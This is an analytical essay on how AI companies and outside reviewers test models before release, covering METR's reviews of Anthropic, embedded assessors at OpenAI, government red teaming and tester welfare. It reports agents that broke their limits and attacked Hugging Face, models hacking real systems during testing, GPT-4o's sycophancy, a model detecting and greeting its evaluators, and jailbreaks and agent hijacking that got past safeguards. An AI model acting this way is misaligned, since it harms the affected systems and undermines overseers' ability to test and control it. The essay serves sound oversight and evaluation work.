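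Companies also choose which cases to publish. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed no more than about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of an agent. The undisclosed incidents may all have been minor, or some may have been worse.

Harms that outsiders can see are more likely to become public. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and people recognised themselves in Grok's pictures. If an email assistant occasionally leaves a deadline out of a summary, though, customers may blame themselves for missing it. Reports of stopped releases are incomplete too. After *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company confirmed it, but other companies may have abandoned models without outsiders finding out.

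Readers can learn little about how often a process works from one case, even if the account is honest. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. If the April update was one of the five and the only one that did harm, the observed failure rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 72%. The process could almost never fail or usually fail. If a provider published the result of every release, including the uneventful ones, readers could better estimate how often its process fails.

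Because we now know that the alert on 27 June mattered, the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. To judge the staff who let the test continue, we would need to know how many similar alerts they had received that month and how many were harmless. If 199 out of 200 were false alarms, continuing may have been an understandable mistake, though the possible damage could still have justified a pause.

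### Lessons shared by several cases

In both failures that OpenAI has described in detail, somebody noticed a problem in time. Testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o, and a team saw agents breaking their limits more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. More testing might have helped, but OpenAI also needed to act on what it had already seen. After each failure, it changed its rules on when to stop. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests such rules can work when a commercial deadline is near.

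Before testing begins, a provider can write down which findings would stop the release, who must hear about them and who may overrule them. The maker of the email assistant might decide that any unapproved payment message will stop the launch until engineers fix the fault and retest the assistant. A manager who wants to launch anyway would then have to overrule a written condition, which is harder than dismissing a tester's vague concern.

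The same two failures also involved gaps in OpenAI's checks. It had no release test for sycophancy, and its monitors were not running on the cyber evaluations. OpenAI could not detect flattery from high mathematics scores, or an attack in the cyber evaluations by monitoring other work. A release report should therefore list the foreseeable harms that nobody tested for alongside the test results.

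A provider may need safeguards well before release. The danger extends beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The systems around a model need the most protection when testers have removed the model's own safeguards. For a model that can use tools, the first risk assessment should include the risks of testing it.

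## Outside reviews, interviews and surveys of providers' practice

Most of what the public knows about testing before release comes from the companies that did it. Outside groups have begun to check some of this work using private reports, internal records and conversations with staff. Academics have also interviewed red teamers and studied how the work affects them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

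Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for this conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

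This reasoning gives little assurance about later models. If a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, a more capable successor loses that protection even if the company keeps all its safeguards.

METR's reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

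Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they could not check whether the report described Anthropic's evidence accurately. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions. The unused veto still matters because outsiders may never hear about a review that a company blocks.

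In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with its conclusion, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

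METR (2026) also warned in March that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested, a problem that Anthropic's August report lists among its own weak points.

### What METR saw and the public did not

METR had much better access for two reviews it published on 5 November 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain them. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

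Anthropic's public report said AI was speeding up the company's own research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with all this, but "about 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

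METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this risk.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

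Some reviews have been less heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. The Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports that they also received company computers and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

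Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement would not work. Anthropic's chief executive had compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that the company can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

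METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not stopped it from disagreeing with Anthropic, although outsiders cannot tell whether the ties softened its criticism. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can only advise Anthropic and publish what it finds, whereas a bank supervisor has legal powers.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because by then a model may already have done harm from inside the company, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Testers who only question the model cannot examine the company's procedures, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

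Apollo Research encountered this last problem in October 2026, when it tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon for deception and covert action. The model misbehaved much less often than its predecessors, but it also mentioned more often that it was being tested. In one case it greeted the evaluators in its written reasoning. Apollo therefore had less confidence that the lower rate of misbehavior reflected a real improvement.

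In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of their terms, and two of the organisations published their own accounts.

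| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal calculations of models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a separate test of monitoring may follow |
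| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions of an outside review. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one internal OpenAI model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also examine selected tests, many records of earlier runs, and the documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

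Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since such a model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it, so somebody above OpenAI's management should at least see the evidence.

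Apollo works under similar rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

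OpenAI's protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict moves between a reviewer and the company under review. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and supplies equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest.

Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contract for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the offer, which suggests it values its independence. Still, its work is better seen as technical help for OpenAI than as an audit.

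### The dispute over access

Critics say these pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. This rule may deter an engineer from reporting a problem that managers have ignored.

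OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

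The critics are right about Altman's specific promise, because two participants describe their access as more limited than he promised. The pilots could still be useful, which is why Mowshowitz welcomes them. He also notes that nobody forced OpenAI to start them. Whether they lead to broader access will be clearer in 2027, when Transluce expects to return.

### Testing by governments

Two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. That November, the British and American bodies published the results of a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks.

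OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the model. This could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

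The quick repair is good evidence that outside testing can improve a product. But customers were already using the product when CAISI completed the attack, so the checks before release had missed the flaw. Government testers may know about weapons or hostile states' methods that private testers cannot study, which makes them most useful for the severe risks that companies' frameworks cover. Under these agreements, they could advise a company but could not block a release.

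OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered deception, cyberattacks, and the model's ability to work alone for long periods and to plan laboratory work.

### Interviews with red teamers

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) draws on interviews with 28 people from varied backgrounds who tried to make language models fail. They did it mainly out of curiosity and for fun, and with some concern about harm. The paper identifies 12 strategies and 35 techniques, and finds that people relied heavily on experiment and on each other's ideas. These findings help explain why one inventive participant can change the result of a competition, and why Microsoft lets its testers see each other's examples.

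The interviews provide less information about how a company uses its testers' findings. The participants were not representative of providers' staff, and the researchers studied people who attacked models by hand, before automated attacks became so common. Researchers studying practice inside providers would ask testers how often managers overruled them, how many of their findings engineers fixed, and whether they had enough time. They would also need to protect testers' identities, since employees may not answer honestly if a manager can recognise their replies.

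Majumdar and colleagues collect other criticisms from published research. Most employees who red team AI have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics. Most testing is in English. Most AI experts also fail to consider harm by insiders. A team testing the email assistant, for example, might test thoroughly for hidden instructions from strangers but never consider what an employee with access to customers' mailboxes could do.

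### The psychological cost to testers

Majumdar and colleagues note that reading harmful material and having to think like an abuser can cause red teamers psychological harm and make them less productive. Pendse and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, consider this a matter of workplace safety. They explain that, unlike content moderators, who see abuse that somebody else has written, red teamers may have to invent the abuse, play the person committing it, and keep the conversation going until the model responds.

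Pendse and colleagues therefore look for ideas in other professions with similar demands, including acting, mental health care and conflict photography. Actors, for example, have ways of leaving a disturbing role behind after a performance. A provider could similarly end a session with a discussion in which testers step out of the part they played. It could also limit testers' hours on the worst material, pay for counselling, and let them refuse subjects close to their own experience.

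The paper argues by analogy with comparable work. It does not count how many red teamers become ill or test whether any of these measures would help them. To find out, researchers could survey testers before and after an exercise and compare them with colleagues who test ordinary software. They would have to include contractors and people who have left, because a survey of current employees would miss anyone who quit over the work.

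Providers have a practical reason to act before such studies exist, because a distressed tester may avoid the most upsetting prompts and so make the product look safer than it is. Automating more of the attacks would expose testers to less upsetting material, but people would still have to judge the ambiguous answers, which may include some of the most disturbing.

### The organisation around the model

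Majumdar and colleagues mainly criticise AI red teams for concentrating on models and neglecting the organisations and people around them. They divide a system's life into seven stages and propose red teaming at each. When the product is only an idea, the team would ask who wants it and why, what new problems it might create, and what the company must never allow it to do. At the design stage, the team would ask how people might come to rely too much on the product and whether the planned oversight is practical.

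For the email assistant, a conventional red team might check whether a filter raises an alert when an account sends hundreds of payment requests. An organisational test would send that alert on a Saturday night and record who reads it, how long they take, and whether they have the authority to close the account.

OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed an alert before the Hugging Face attack, which supports this criticism. Rehearsing how staff would respond might have revealed that weakness, but testing the model with more attacks would not have.

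However, the criticism does not apply to every team. Google's team also tests the company's defenders, and Microsoft's tests complete products. Wider exercises also cost more and are harder to repeat. A company with a small budget might reasonably test the product and one emergency procedure instead of spreading its effort across all seven stages.

### Ratings of companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* comparing companies' risk management. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control or causing a similar catastrophe.

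The experts relied on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. A company may therefore get a low grade because it discloses little, even if its internal work is good, or a higher grade than its practice deserves because it publishes an impressive policy. The overall grade also depends on how much weight each area receives. A buyer of an email assistant, who cares mostly about privacy and fraud, may learn little from an overall grade that includes plans for superintelligence.

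The institute's campaigning doesn't make the grades wrong, and its experts give reasons that companies can dispute. But the 2025 grades date from before Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI lost control of its agents. Reviews based on internal evidence, like METR's, are better for judging whether a company did what it promised, while the index applies the same criteria to more companies.

### Reassurance and protection

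In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) examined industry cases and surveyed the research literature. They found little agreement on what red teaming covers, how to do it or what should happen afterwards. They accept that companies may be doing useful work in private, but think that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that look protective but do little.

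Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is only for show when a company has no process for recording problems, ranking them, repairing them and checking the repairs. They don't expect a company to fix every problem its testers find, but it should know which ones remain.

People who run red teams can reply that they promise less than the critics suggest. Microsoft's team, for example, says that securing a system never ends. Red teamers can also point to changes that a purely decorative exercise would not have produced. OpenAI took a day to repair the flaws that CAISI found, and Anthropic's outside testers exposed weaknesses that led the company to redesign its filters.

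This reply is a good answer to the claim that red teaming achieves nothing, but a weaker one to the claim that companies give the public more confidence than their tests justify. METR twice agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low but found the company's evidence inadequate. It agreed partly because the models could not yet do enough harm, so a customer who credited the safeguards for the low risk would have been too confident in them.

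Red teaming can improve a product and still mislead people about how safe it is. A provider can reduce this risk by publishing which serious findings it fixed, which it accepted, and which parts of the product nobody tested. It can withhold the details of an attack and still report, for example, that testers found 12 serious flaws, engineers fixed nine, and a named manager accepted the other three. If an outside assessor is allowed to confirm those figures, the public will not have to rely on the provider's word alone.
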